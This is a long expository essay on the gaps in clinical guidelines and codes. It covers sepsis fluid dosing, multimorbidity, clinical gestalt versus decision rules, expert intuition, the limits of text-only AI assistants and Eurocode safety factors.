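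A panel that follows this advice will mention an obvious step mainly when some clinicians are getting it wrong. In 2016 regulators asked a panel on chronic pain to state that patients considering opioids should hear about other treatments first. Everybody on the panel would have thought this obvious, but the regulators had found clinicians who didn't do it, and they wanted a respected document to cite. Somebody who learned medicine entirely from guidelines would therefore miss many of the obvious steps that doctors remember to take.

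Panels do not seem to apply the conditions consistently. Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, finds that panels use the statements both too much and too little. Some panels look for evidence, find hardly any, and then call their advice good practice because they believe in it anyway. Others grade advice that never needed grading. She considers two of the conditions subjective, the large benefit and the poor use of time. An older test, whether the opposite advice would be laughable, depends on the culture and the context. For example, the outsider on the ward would not have found it laughable to wait four hours.

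Norris also objects that the label covers very different things. "Clean the skin with antiseptic before an injection" is good practice, but a patient's right to affordable care is a principle, and the case for using a parachute rests on the law of gravity. She proposes sorting advice into five types by what supports it: reviews of research, basic science, experience of putting treatments into practice, human rights and ethics, or professional norms. Nobody has yet tested whether panels or readers would find this easier, and little is known about how readers understand the current statements.

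If the conditions are subjective, a reader can't safely infer much from what a guideline leaves out. The panel may have thought the point too obvious to include, but it may also have disagreed about it, lacked evidence or never thought of it.

The conditions can loosen in use. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), an international guideline on treating severe infection in adults, adopted six criteria for good practice statements. One is that the statement "addressed a necessary practice". That may only be imprecise wording, but a practice can be necessary even when doctors don't need to be told about it. For example, one of the resulting statements is that sepsis is a medical emergency and that treatment should begin immediately. The practice is certainly necessary. Doctors in intensive care may not need the message, although a tired doctor in a crowded emergency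 department might.

### Why a trained reader is better off without it

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of why people leave things out when they talk. *Logic and Conversation* (1975) describes several maxims that cooperative speakers follow. Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the current purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. If a mechanic mending a car needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, not two or six.

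Grice wasn't sure the second part was needed, since saying too much might simply waste time. But he noticed that extra information can also mislead, because listeners assume it has a point. If the ward sheet said "Make sure the cuff is on the patient's arm", a nurse would wonder what incident had prompted the instruction. She might also start to skim, so a sheet with forty instructions is worse for her if she needs only two of them.

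The maxim also explains the outsider's mistake. A listener who trusts a speaker to say enough will conclude that whatever the speaker left out doesn't matter. The sheet gives one reason to call the doctor, an upper figure below 90, so the outsider concludes that a figure of 98 is no reason to call. His inference would be sound if a cooperative writer had written the sheet for him. The nurse knows what the writer expected her to know, so she doesn't draw that conclusion.

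How much information the maxim requires therefore depends on the reader, and a sheet that tells a nurse enough can tell an outsider too little. In conversation, a puzzled listener usually solves this by asking. A guideline panel can't see when its readers are confused, and one guideline can't suit patients, payers and specialists alike.

### A dose of fluid for a patient with heart failure

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and doctors give fluid through a vein to refill the vessels. In heart failure, the heart pumps or fills poorly, and extra fluid can back up into the lungs. A patient with both conditions therefore needs fluid for the sepsis but is at risk from it because of the heart failure.

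Take a man who weighs 80 kg, is 1.7 m tall and has had heart failure for years. He comes in with pneumonia and an upper blood pressure of 85, and the doctor diagnoses sepsis. The 2026 guideline suggests "at least 30 mL/kg" of a salt solution in the first three hours:

30 mL/kg × 80 kg = 2,400 mL = 2.4 litres

That is about 800 mL an hour. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. The guideline adds that the doctor should consider the patient's individual characteristics when choosing the volume, reassess the patient often, and use an adjusted or ideal weight if the patient's body mass index is over 30. This man's index is 80 ÷ 1.7² = 27.7, so the doctor can use his actual weight. If he were 1.5 m tall, his index would be 35.6, and the guideline's table would give 1.9 litres.

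Anybody who tries to check that last figure meets a small gap of its own. The note under the table gives this formula:

adjusted weight = ideal weight + 0.4 × (actual weight − adjusted weight)

Adjusted weight appears on both sides of the equation, evidently by mistake. The usual formula subtracts *ideal* weight inside the brackets. A hospital pharmacist would correct this without pausing because she has used the formula hundreds of times.

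The table below sorts what the doctor needs to know by where she can find it.

| Question | The recommendation and its remarks | Elsewhere in the guideline | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much fluid? | At least 2.4 litres | Harm generally comes with far larger volumes, for example over 50 mL/kg, which is 4 litres for him | Whether his 80 kg includes several litres of fluid that he has retained because of his heart |
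| How fast? | Within three hours | Start immediately | How much to give before stopping to examine him |
| Does his heart failure matter? | Consider "individual patient characteristics" | One study linked giving less than 30 mL/kg to more deaths, even in heart failure. Heart failure is also a factor in choosing how much to give after the first 2.4 litres | Whether the low pressure comes from the infection or from the heart itself |
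| When should she stop? | Reassess often, and avoid giving too little or too much | See whether raising his legs makes the heart pump more, and follow his blood lactate and how fast colour returns to a pressed fingertip | What fluid in the lungs sounds like, and how hard he can breathe before she should worry |

The list of 129 statements in the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* mentions heart failure only once, as an example in a remark about patients who are still doing poorly after the first 30 mL/kg of fluid. During that first 30 mL/kg, which is 2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient, the doctor has to recognise for herself that "individual patient characteristics" includes a weak heart. Any doctor would, so the wording follows Grice's maxim of saying no more than is needed.

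Most of the last column is missing from the guideline but is in textbooks, so it probably appears many times in a language model's training data. Only the last entry comes close to what Polanyi called tacit knowledge, since a doctor learns what wet lungs sound like by listening to them.

The guideline also includes a criterion that the ward sheet left out. Prescott and colleagues say that fluid is needed when the upper pressure is below 90, but also when it is "markedly below known baseline". A fall from 150 to 98 would surely count. They don't say how large a fall must be to count as "marked", which is the kind of gap we would expect from Ryle's argument.

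In a few places the panel reports what its members do where evidence is lacking. If the man's pressure stays low after the fluid, the guideline suggests drugs that tighten the blood vessels, given through an ordinary vein at first if there is no line into a large central vein. The panel couldn't recommend how long to continue this way, so it surveyed its members. Among those who use ordinary veins, 46.6% do so for up to six hours, 13.8% for up to a day, and 27.6% have no fixed limit. The panel doesn't endorse any of these practices. The spread suggests that training doesn't supply a single answer that the guideline could have included.

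### When training gives the wrong answer

The evidence is mixed on whether a competent doctor improves on the guideline's crude number. According to *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation*, a review that discusses the campaign's 2021 edition, doctors often avoid giving the full 30 mL/kg to septic patients with heart failure or kidney failure. Yet many studies found that, after the full dose, such patients had no more complications, needed no more time on a ventilator and were no more likely to die than patients without those illnesses. Their blood vessels, like other patients', widen in sepsis, which makes room for the fluid.

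In the study in the table, patients who came to an emergency department with sepsis were more likely to die in hospital if they didn't get 30 mL/kg within three hours, and this was also true of patients with heart failure. If the low doses caused the extra deaths, the doctors' caution was killing people, and an outsider who just multiplied 30 mL by the patient's weight in kilograms and gave 2.4 litres would have done better.

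But that study was retrospective and did not assign doses at random. Doctors may have held back fluid from the patients who already looked worst, and those patients would have died more often at any dose. The reassuring studies that are observational have a similar problem. If doctors gave the full dose only to heart patients who seemed able to tolerate it, the good results would reflect the doctors' judgement as much as the dose.

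Others think the fixed dose is the mistake. *Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient*, a review about people whose hearts squeeze normally but fill poorly, reports criticism of the 2021 edition for recommending the same dose for everybody. *Personalized fluid resuscitation may reduce mortality in septic shock*, a 2026 meta-analysis of randomised trials, reaches the conclusion in its title. It also cites evidence that emergency staff are poor at estimating weight. If someone guesses that the 80 kg man weighs 65 kg, he gets 450 mL less than the guideline intends, even before anyone decides whether to adjust the dose for his heart.

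The campaign's panel pooled 18 randomised trials of a related approach, giving fluid according to how the heart responds to it. The best estimate was 28 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range ran from 65 fewer to 19 more. Tailoring the dose to the heart's measured response looks promising, but this is weak support for a doctor who holds back fluid because the patient has a bad heart.

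Even the experts who write guidelines disagree about how much fluid to give. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine co-sponsors the campaign, but its own fluid guideline suggests "up to 30 mL/kg", while the campaign suggests at least that much. For this man, 2.4 litres is the maximum under the society's guideline and the minimum under the campaign's. An assistant that retrieved only one of them would give a clear, correctly cited answer, and the doctor might never learn of the disagreement.

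Guideline authors also make assumptions about the hospital. In a trial in Zambia, patients with sepsis and low blood pressure received either usual care or an early fluid protocol. Those on the protocol received a median of 3.5 litres in six hours, against 2.0 litres with usual care, and 48.1% of them died in hospital, against 33%. The staff had watched for trouble by checking neck veins, breathing rate and oxygen levels. Prescott and colleagues note that 3.5 litres was at least 70 mL/kg for these patients, far more than the campaign suggests, and warn that too much fluid is more dangerous where few ventilators are available. A panel from rich hospitals could easily have assumed that ventilators would be available. The campaign now recruits partly to avoid such assumptions, and 38% of its 2026 panel had worked in low- or middle-income countries.

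### One patient and five guidelines

The man with sepsis has two conditions, and a single guideline could at least have covered both. Many older patients have more, and each condition has its own guideline. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases* (Boyd, Darer and colleagues, 2005) takes a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and chronic lung disease, all of moderate severity, and applies the guideline for each condition to her.

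She ended up with 12 medicines, taken in 19 doses at five times of day and costing $406 a month. She also had 14 other things to do, such as exercising, following a diet and checking her feet. Some of the treatments could work against each other. For example, anti-inflammatory painkillers for arthritis can raise blood pressure. Boyd and colleagues looked at guidelines for nine common chronic conditions, and most of the guidelines did not discuss how their advice applied to an older person with several of these conditions.

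Each guideline may be sound by itself, but each panel assumed a doctor who would look at the whole list, see that no 79-year-old could follow all of it, and decide what mattered most to the patient. The main concern in the study was that American insurers were starting to pay doctors for following guidelines. A doctor who used her judgement and dropped four of the medicines might have scored worse than one who prescribed them all.

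Panels can't solve this by writing a guideline for every combination. Boyd and colleagues started from the 15 most common chronic conditions, which make 105 possible pairs and 3,003 sets of five. Few of those sets will ever have a trial of their own, partly because researchers often exclude patients with several illnesses.

Things have improved since, mostly through advice about how to combine guidelines. The American Geriatrics Society published principles for treating older people with several conditions in 2012, and American diabetes guidelines now allow looser blood sugar targets for older people with other serious illnesses. Progress within the single-disease guidelines was slower. In *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, Dumbreck and colleagues (2015) checked 12 British guidelines against each other, ten years after Boyd's study. They found 32 potentially serious conflicts between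 drugs recommended in the type 2 diabetes guideline and the other 11 conditions, 27 of which involved chronic kidney disease. The guidelines rarely pointed out interactions between the drugs they recommended, although anyone could have found them by comparing the guidelines and checking a standard drug reference.

In 2016 NICE published a guideline on multimorbidity, its term for having two or more long-term conditions. It warns that the evidence behind single-disease recommendations often comes from people who have only that disease and take fewer medicines. It suggests that doctors consider a different approach for anyone on 10 to 14 regular medicines, which would include Boyd's patient with her 12. The doctor should ask what matters most to the patient, and which treatments help her too little to be worth the trouble. The guideline names bisphosphonates, the usual type of drug for osteoporosis,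 as a candidate for stopping. Once a patient has taken one for three years, the doctor should tell her that there is no consistent evidence of further benefit and discuss whether to continue. For most other medicines, the guideline leaves the doctor and patient to decide together.

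## Clinical gestalt compared with written rules

When a guideline leaves a decision to the doctor, as NICE does with most of an older patient's medicines, the patient depends on the doctor's judgement. *Clinical gestalt* is a clinician's overall judgement of a patient, formed without a scoring rule. A protocol that leaves it out is missing something valuable if the judgement is accurate, but if a formula does as well, much of what guidelines leave to judgement could be written down.

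A *decision rule* is a published formula or score that turns a few recorded findings into a probability or a recommendation. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) describes how these rules are built. Researchers record findings from many patients, learn which patients had the disease, and calculate a weight for each finding. One rule for predicting nausea after an operation gives a weight of 1.27 for being female, 0.78 for taking opioids afterwards, 0.72 for not smoking and 0.65 for a history of such sickness. The weights are on a log-odds scale, so being female multiplies the odds of nausea by e^1.27, or about 3.6.

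Researchers should then test the rule on new patients and find out whether care improves when doctors use it. Only 12 of 434 rules for primary care had been studied for their effect on practice.

### How researchers score an impression

To test gestalt, researchers ask a clinician to write down a probability, or tick a box such as "low suspicion", before anyone knows the outcome. They then follow the patients for some weeks and compare the clinician's judgements with the outcomes. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the clinician flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the clinician clears. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times as common a judgement is among patients with the disease as among those without it. The *area under the curve* is the chance that the clinician rated a randomly chosen patient with the disease as higher risk than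 a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Mokhtari, Dryver and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt*, followed 1,151 people who came to a Swedish emergency department with chest pain. Of these, 146 (12.7%) had acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and unstable angina. The doctors considered the syndrome "obvious" in 21 patients, 17 of whom had it.

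likelihood ratio = (17 ÷ 146) ÷ (4 ÷ 1,005) ≈ 29

prior odds = 146 ÷ 1,005 = 0.145

posterior odds = 0.145 × 29 = 4.2

posterior probability = 4.2 ÷ (1 + 4.2) = 81%

Seventeen out of 21 is also 81%. The figures match because the ratio came from these same patients. The ratio is more useful in other settings. In a clinic where only 2% of people with chest pain have the syndrome, the same judgement would raise the chance to 37%, if the doctors there were equally good at spotting it.

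The last step in using likelihood ratios, converting odds back to probability, is easy to forget. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* (Dezman, Mattu and Body, 2017) works through the case of a 50-year-old man with central chest pain like indigestion. It starts from a 16% chance of heart trouble, multiplies in three small likelihood ratios and arrives at 27%. But 0.27 is his odds, and the probability is 21%. The error does not change the paper's conclusion, because even with a normal electrocardiogram (ECG) his chance is about 5%, and many clinicians would not send anyone home at more than 1%.

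### Doctors and rules on the same patients

The broadest comparison is *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015). It covers 31 studies, across 13 conditions, that applied both a rule and a doctor's judgement to the same patients. The studies made 46 comparisons. For each one, Sanders and colleagues looked at how many patients the doctor and the rule each cleared, and how many of those patients had the disease.

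Written rules and clinical gestalt missed a similar proportion of diagnoses in 36 comparisons. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two, and in those two it also raised more false alarms.

"Similar" only means that a statistical test found no clear difference, and some studies were far too small to find one. One study of ankle injuries had 18 patients, three of them with fractures. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, doctors had filled in a structured form about the patient, which may have improved their judgement by making them check things they would otherwise have skipped. Other flaws favoured the rules, because researchers often applied a rule afterwards and may have known who had the disease. Sanders and colleagues judged the risk of bias high or unclear on at least two counts in 27 of the 31 studies.

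Many of the apparent differences between doctors' judgment and written rules come from using different cutoffs. In a study of 8,138 people who might have had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, doctors counted a patient as low risk if they put the chance below 15%. They flagged 71% of the clots and cleared 67% of the patients. The PERC rule, which clears a patient only if none of its eight warning signs is present, flagged 96% of the clots but cleared just 24% of the patients. Doctors would presumably also have missed fewer clots if they had been told to clear only the very safest patients.

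In other studies, the gap between doctors and written rules was too large for that explanation. When doctors judged which of 1,065 children with head injuries needed a brain scan, they caught 95% of the abnormalities and cleared 81% of the children. A set of written criteria caught 89% and cleared 54%. For bacteria in the blood of hospital patients, a rule caught 97% of cases and doctors caught only 53%, but the rule cleared 52% of patients and the doctors cleared 79%.

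Researchers have compared gestalt with written rules most often for pulmonary embolism, and one of the best results for gestalt comes from Penaloza and colleagues' analysis of 1,038 emergency patients. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* (Thomas, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the area under the curve in that analysis was 0.81 for gestalt, 0.71 for the Wells score and 0.66 for the revised Geneva score. Of the patients whom doctors rated low risk, 7.6% had a clot, compared with about 13% of those whom either score rated low risk. The paper also describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which gestalt had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 51%, while the Wells score, with its lower cut-off, had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 58%. These figures come from different studies, so they aren't a direct comparison, but they suggest that Penaloza and colleagues' analysis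 shows gestalt at its best.

The Wells score also includes the clinician's own judgement, whereas the revised Geneva score uses only objective criteria, as *Are all pulmonary embolism clinical decision rules equal* points out. A computer can add up the other Wells items, but a doctor has to decide whether an embolism is at least as likely as any other explanation. If she thinks it is, she adds three points. Only scores below two count as low risk, so her judgement alone can move a patient out of the low-risk group.

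A doctor also has to think of an embolism before looking up a rule for it. *I Can't Find Anything Wrong* reports interviews with 28 family doctors, who suspected an embolism when nothing else fitted, when the patient had suddenly changed, when they had a gut feeling that something was seriously wrong, or when they had missed an embolism before. None of them used a rule to reach the diagnosis.

### Why two studies of chest pain disagree

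Gestalt performed very well in the Swedish study. None of the 441 patients in the "no suspicion" group had acute coronary syndrome within 30 days, which gave a likelihood ratio of about 0.01. The study's counts work out to an area under the curve of about 0.88. Kline and Stubblefield (2013), in *Clinician Gestalt Estimate of Pretest Probability for Acute Coronary Syndrome*, got a much poorer result from 840 American patients with chest pain and breathlessness. The area under the curve was 0.64 for clinicians and 0.78 for a computer program that matched each patient to earlier ones with the same features.

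The main difference is probably in the patients. Kline and Stubblefield included only people with an inconclusive ECG and no obvious diagnosis. The Swedish researchers included nearly everyone, so their doctors' results also counted the easy cases, in which the patient clearly did or did not have the syndrome. The American figure is also imprecise because only 23 of the 840 patients had the syndrome. The true area under the curve could plausibly be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.77.

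The Swedish doctors also knew more, because they had seen the ECG and the first result for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The form they filled in suggested definitions, such as "obvious" for typical symptoms with certain new ECG changes. Doctors could ignore the suggested definitions, but including them on the form made the "gestalt" in this study partly a written rule.

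Troponin also counted towards the final diagnosis, which makes any judgement based on troponin look more accurate. For patients who went straight home and did not return to the hospital or die within 30 days, the diagnosis came from the emergency doctor's own notes. Mokhtari and colleagues thought they had missed few cases this way.

Their own data show how much the tests contributed. Pain that a doctor considered typical of a heart attack had a likelihood ratio of 4.9 among all the patients. Among those with a normal ECG and troponin, the ratio fell to 1.6, and its range of uncertainty included 1, which would mean that typical pain did not change the probability of a heart attack. Dezman and colleagues found something similar in 912 patients with inconclusive ECGs. Doctors' ratings of how typical the pain was had an area under the curve of 0.54 to 0.55, whether the doctors were novices or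 experienced. In a third study, British doctors' overall impressions had an area of 0.76. If they had sent home everybody they thought probably or definitely free of the syndrome, they would have missed about four of the 81 heart attacks.

Doctors therefore judge chest pain well mostly when they have informative test results. An assistant that read the same results could presumably match much of that performance.

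Clinicians can also rank patients by risk quite well but greatly overestimate the risk itself, an error that the area under the curve does not measure. The clinicians in Kline and Stubblefield's study put the average chance of acute coronary syndrome at 17%, when the true rate was 2.7%. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 doctors read short case descriptions. Their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer before any test was 10%, compared with 0.2% in the published evidence. A doctor who overestimates like this will order too many scans, even if she ranks her patients correctly.

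### Gut feelings about children and nurses' worry

Gestalt works better for infection. In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025) asked doctors in Basel for a quick judgement of 444 patients with signs of infection, before any blood results. The doctors' judgements had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 for bacterial infection, compared with 0.76 for C-reactive protein, a standard blood marker, and 0.65 for the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The score is a weak comparison because it is designed to find patients who are getting worse, whatever the cause. The doctors were much worse at predicting death. They gave 82 patients a better than even chance of dying within a month, and about a fifth of those patients died.

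Doctors who treat young children have to find a very few serious infections among many colds. The University of Oxford's *Doctors' gut feeling should not be ignored* describes a study by Ann Van den Bruel and her colleagues of 3,890 children in Belgian primary care. According to their 2012 paper, doctors examined 3,369 of the children and judged them not severely ill, but six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt that something was wrong in 46 of the 3,369 despite the examination, including two of the six.

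That gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5, nearly as high as for an "obvious" case in Sweden. But the prior chance was only about 0.2%, so a gut feeling raised it to just 4%. Acting on every such feeling could have caught two of the six sick children, with 44 false alarms. That may well be worthwhile if the doctor only takes a second look, but not if every alarm means a night in hospital. The ratio also rests on just two children, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 82.

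Other studies are less encouraging. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, 518 clinicians in England assessed 8,394 children with coughs. Their gut feelings mostly reflected ordinary findings such as crackles in the chest, pallor, fast breathing and a parent's report of low energy. After the researchers adjusted for such findings, gut feeling had no association with whether the child came back. But the clinicians prescribed more antibiotics and made more referrals when they felt uneasy, which may have prevented some of the problems they expected. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that gut feeling was of limited use for predicting serious bacterial infection, but that a doctor's sense that the child would be fine did predict that there was none.

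The evidence for nurses' judgment on hospital wards is stronger. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses at the Mayo Clinic to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and whenever it changed, which produced scores for 31,159 patient-shifts. On an average day, 0.15% of patients moved to intensive care, compared with 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4 and 5.8% after a 4. The likelihood ratios were about 18 and 40, respectively. Reviewers who didn't know the scores confirmed 77% of the deteriorations the nurses had identified.

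Part of this may be self-fulfilling, since a worried nurse calls a doctor and patients usually reach intensive care because somebody called. That seems a poor reason to dismiss the result, because raising the alarm is the nurse's job, but it makes the figure of 40 look more impressive than it is. Even at the highest level of worry, about 94% of patients didn't go to intensive care the next day.

Protocols have begun to include these feelings. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, note that early warning systems often count a nurse's worry as a reason to call for help when the other signs look normal. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for sick children, with a sensitivity of 97%, that lists the clinician's gut feeling alongside breathlessness, a high temperature and, in toddlers, diarrhoea. The ward sheet could likewise include an instruction to call the doctor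 "if you are worried". That would help the nurse, who might otherwise have felt she needed a number to justify the call, but it would not have helped the outsider who read 98, because he wasn't worried.

### Meehl's case for the formula

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies in which experts and simple formulas had predicted the same things, such as who would do well in training or who would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Later reviews agreed. Sanders and colleagues summarise them as finding that formulas predict better than clinicians when both have the same information, and also when clinicians can gather any other information they want.

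Meehl argued that experts may be very good at noticing things but are inconsistent when they weigh what they notice in their heads. A doctor who is tired, or who missed an embolism last week, may judge the same findings differently. A formula gives the same answer every time, using weights derived from past patients' outcomes. If the clinician's extra impressions are mostly noise, adding them makes the prediction worse.

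He also supplied the best-known exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for the injury, so any sensible person would overrule it. The gap in a protocol is often a missing fact of this kind. For the patient whose pressure fell from 150 to 98, the missing fact was his usual pressure, which the sheet did not take into account.

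People who are free to overrule a formula, however, tend to find too many exceptions to it. Cowley and colleagues describe a study of a rule for suspected heart trouble in which doctors could ignore or override its advice. When they did, they spared fewer healthy patients from unnecessary care than if they had always followed the rule.

Meehl's results are hard to reconcile with the near tie that Sanders and colleagues found. Subject matter probably explains some of the difference, since the older reviews mixed medicine with finance, psychology and education. Diagnostic rules are also cruder than the best possible formula, because doctors want something short enough to remember. A medical rule also doesn't really replace the doctor, since somebody has to notice that one leg is swollen before they can count it in the Wells score.

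A rule can also be useful without being more accurate than a doctor's judgement. Before the Ottawa ankle rule, doctors X-rayed many ankles that they thought very unlikely to be broken, and most of the X-rays showed no fracture. The rule reduced the number of X-rays. In one study of 647 patients in Sanders's review, doctors' judgement and the rule each caught 98% of the fractures, but the doctors would have cleared 62% of patients, while the rule would have cleared only 24%. The doctors in that study probably knew that everyone would get an X-ray anyway, so trusting their judgement carried no risk. In ordinary practice, the rule seems to have made doctors more willing to act on what they already believed.

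### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman became known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together in 2009, but they largely agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must offer cues that the expert can notice and that regularly go with what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. People can feel certain without being skilled, so an expert's certainty is not evidence of skill.

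Ward nursing meets both conditions fairly well. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that nurses watch the same patients for hours and soon learn what happened to them. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* lists 37 signs and symptoms behind their worry, which nurses often report before the vital signs change. Nurses seem to get better at this with experience. Reviewers confirmed 68% of the deteriorations identified by first-year nurses and 79% of those identified by more experienced nurses.

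*Emergency medicine* is a mixed case. The symptoms of a heart attack are poor cues, and many are hardly better than a coin toss. The patient leaves for a ward or for home, and the doctor may never hear the outcome. Experience should therefore add little to her judgement of chest pain, and the studies found that it does add little. In Kline and Stubblefield's study, specialists, trainees and physician assistants were about equally accurate. But the same clinicians did much better on pulmonary embolism in the same patients, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81. One possible reason is that a scan can confirm or exclude a clot while the doctor is still on her shift, so she learns from every patient she scans.

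General practice gives doctors very little chance to learn what a serious infection looks like early on. Van den Bruel says that vaccination has made such infections rarer, so doctors have less experience of them than they used to. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, gut feelings about sick children should be unreliable and should not improve with experience. HealthDay's *Doctors' Intuition May Be Key to Spotting Infections in Kids* reports that in the Belgian study, gut feelings were no more accurate in experienced doctors.

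But the gut feelings were still useful, which the conditions don't obviously predict. A likely explanation is that family doctors see thousands of children with ordinary colds, nearly all of whom recover as expected. This regular practice, with clear feedback, teaches them what a child who will be fine looks like. A gut feeling that something is wrong may only mean that a child doesn't look like that. This would explain the many false alarms and why a doctor's reassurance was more informative than her alarm.

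### What a text-only assistant would be missing

Gestalt draws on recorded findings, findings the clinician sees but doesn't record, and how she weighs them all. A text-only assistant is in a different position with each.

An AI assistant can use recorded findings as well as any doctor, if it receives them. The ECG, the troponin and the blood pressure are all in the notes, and they account for much of the doctors' success with chest pain. Many of the findings behind gut feelings about children, such as pallor or fast breathing, can also be recorded. But when a sign is missing from the notes, the assistant can't tell whether the child didn't have it or nobody looked.

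An AI assistant that works only from text lacks the findings that a doctor noticed but didn't record. In the Belgian study, these could include a child who didn't laugh, or a mother who said that this illness was different from the others. A doctor might write such things down, but often won't when she is busy. Other kinds of software may be able to detect some of them. *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* is about teaching a computer to recognise sick people from their faces, which text alone cannot convey.

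*Acute internal medicine physicians' clinical intuition based on acute care telephone referral* (van Dam, Lasso Peña and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much accuracy doctors lose when they can't see the patient. Ten experienced Dutch specialists heard about 333 patients by telephone and predicted, before the patients arrived, who would need admission. The area under the curve for their predictions was 0.72, compared with 0.74 to 0.85 in earlier studies of emergency doctors predicting admission or death. The loss looks modest, but the studies involved different patients and doctors, and the caller had usually seen the patient and could pass on their own alarm.

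If Meehl was right, an assistant might do better than a doctor at *weighing*, because it doesn't get tired and can apply a published score without forgetting an item. But it may not be consistent, because a language model can answer the same question differently when the wording changes. It also learned most of its medicine from what people wrote and not from following patients, so it has had hardly any of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein's standards call for.

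*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), a study from Thessaloniki, compared seven language models with 25 emergency physicians. The physicians had sorted 39,375 patients into five levels of urgency on arrival, and the models then sorted the same patients from their records. The best two models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the physician's level 61.7% of the time and scored 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 Instant agreed with the physicians far less.

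These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the study scored them against the physicians' decisions, so a model that correctly identified a danger the physician had missed would have lost points. The result therefore measures agreement with physicians and can't show who was right. To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients and compare both sets of decisions with the outcomes.

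The Dutch specialists on the telephone also guessed each patient's urgency, on a different five-level scale, and matched the nurse who later saw the patient only 45.2% of the time. Their agreement, on a closely related measure, was 0.48. They had a median of 17 years' experience, so a lack of medical knowledge is very unlikely to explain the mismatches. Some of the models' disagreement with the physicians in Thessaloniki may likewise have come from information missing from the records.

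## Engineering margins and engineering judgement

Unlike a doctor, who can check again in an hour if unsure how ill a patient is, an engineer has to decide how strong to make a column before it carries any load, knowing only roughly what it will carry and how good the concrete will be. Engineers therefore make things stronger than they expect to need. The *margin* is the difference between the load they expect and the load the design can bear. Codes set part of the margin in numbers, but experienced engineers add more by habit, and most of what they add isn't in the codes.

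### How a code sets the margin

The oldest method is a single *safety factor*. If a rope breaks at 300 kg and nobody plans to lift more than 100 kg with it, its safety factor is three. Structural codes now mostly use *partial factors*, which split the margin between the loads and the materials. SCIA's *Eurocode Training* (2015), a manual from a structural software company, explains the version in EN 1990. The engineer starts with deliberately pessimistic *characteristic* values, which are a high estimate of each load and a low estimate of the material's strength, usually one that about 95% of samples would exceed. She then multiplies the loads and divides the strength by their partial factors, and the design passes if the factored strength is at least as large as the factored load.

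The usual load factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the building's own weight, and 1.5 for variable ones, such as people and furniture, which are harder to predict. Take a short concrete column that carries a permanent load of 100 kN and a variable load of 50 kN (1 kN is roughly the weight of 100 kg):

factored load = 1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 50 = 135 + 75 = 210 kN

The usual factor for concrete is 1.5, so the column needs a characteristic strength of at least 210 × 1.5 = 315 kN. That is 2.1 times the unfactored load of 150 kN. Steel is more uniform than concrete, and for many steel members the recommended factor is 1.0, which leaves an overall margin of 1.4.

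These factors aim at a particular chance of failure, which engineers express as a *reliability index*, β. In the simplest case, β is the average margin divided by its standard deviation. Suppose that columns built to this design had an average strength of 440 kN with a standard deviation of 76 kN, so that about 95% of them exceeded 315 kN. Suppose too that the heaviest load in fifty years averaged 145 kN, with a standard deviation of 15 kN. (These figures are invented.) Then:

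β = (440 − 145) ÷ √(76² + 15²) = 295 ÷ 77.5 ≈ 3.8

EN 1990's target for ordinary buildings is a β of 3.8, which means that about one column in 14,000 would fail in fifty years if the margin follows a bell curve. The target β is higher where a collapse could kill many people, as in a concert hall, and one way to reach it is to multiply the load factors by 1.1. The column would then have to be designed for 231 kN.

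The numbers also depend on the country, because national authorities may replace the recommended values with their own, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2008) explains. Under EN 1990, they may also choose a more detailed pair of load formulas, which would give only about 190 kN for this column in an office if the recommended values were used. An assistant that retrieved the European text without the national annex could therefore give a correctly cited figure that is wrong for the site.

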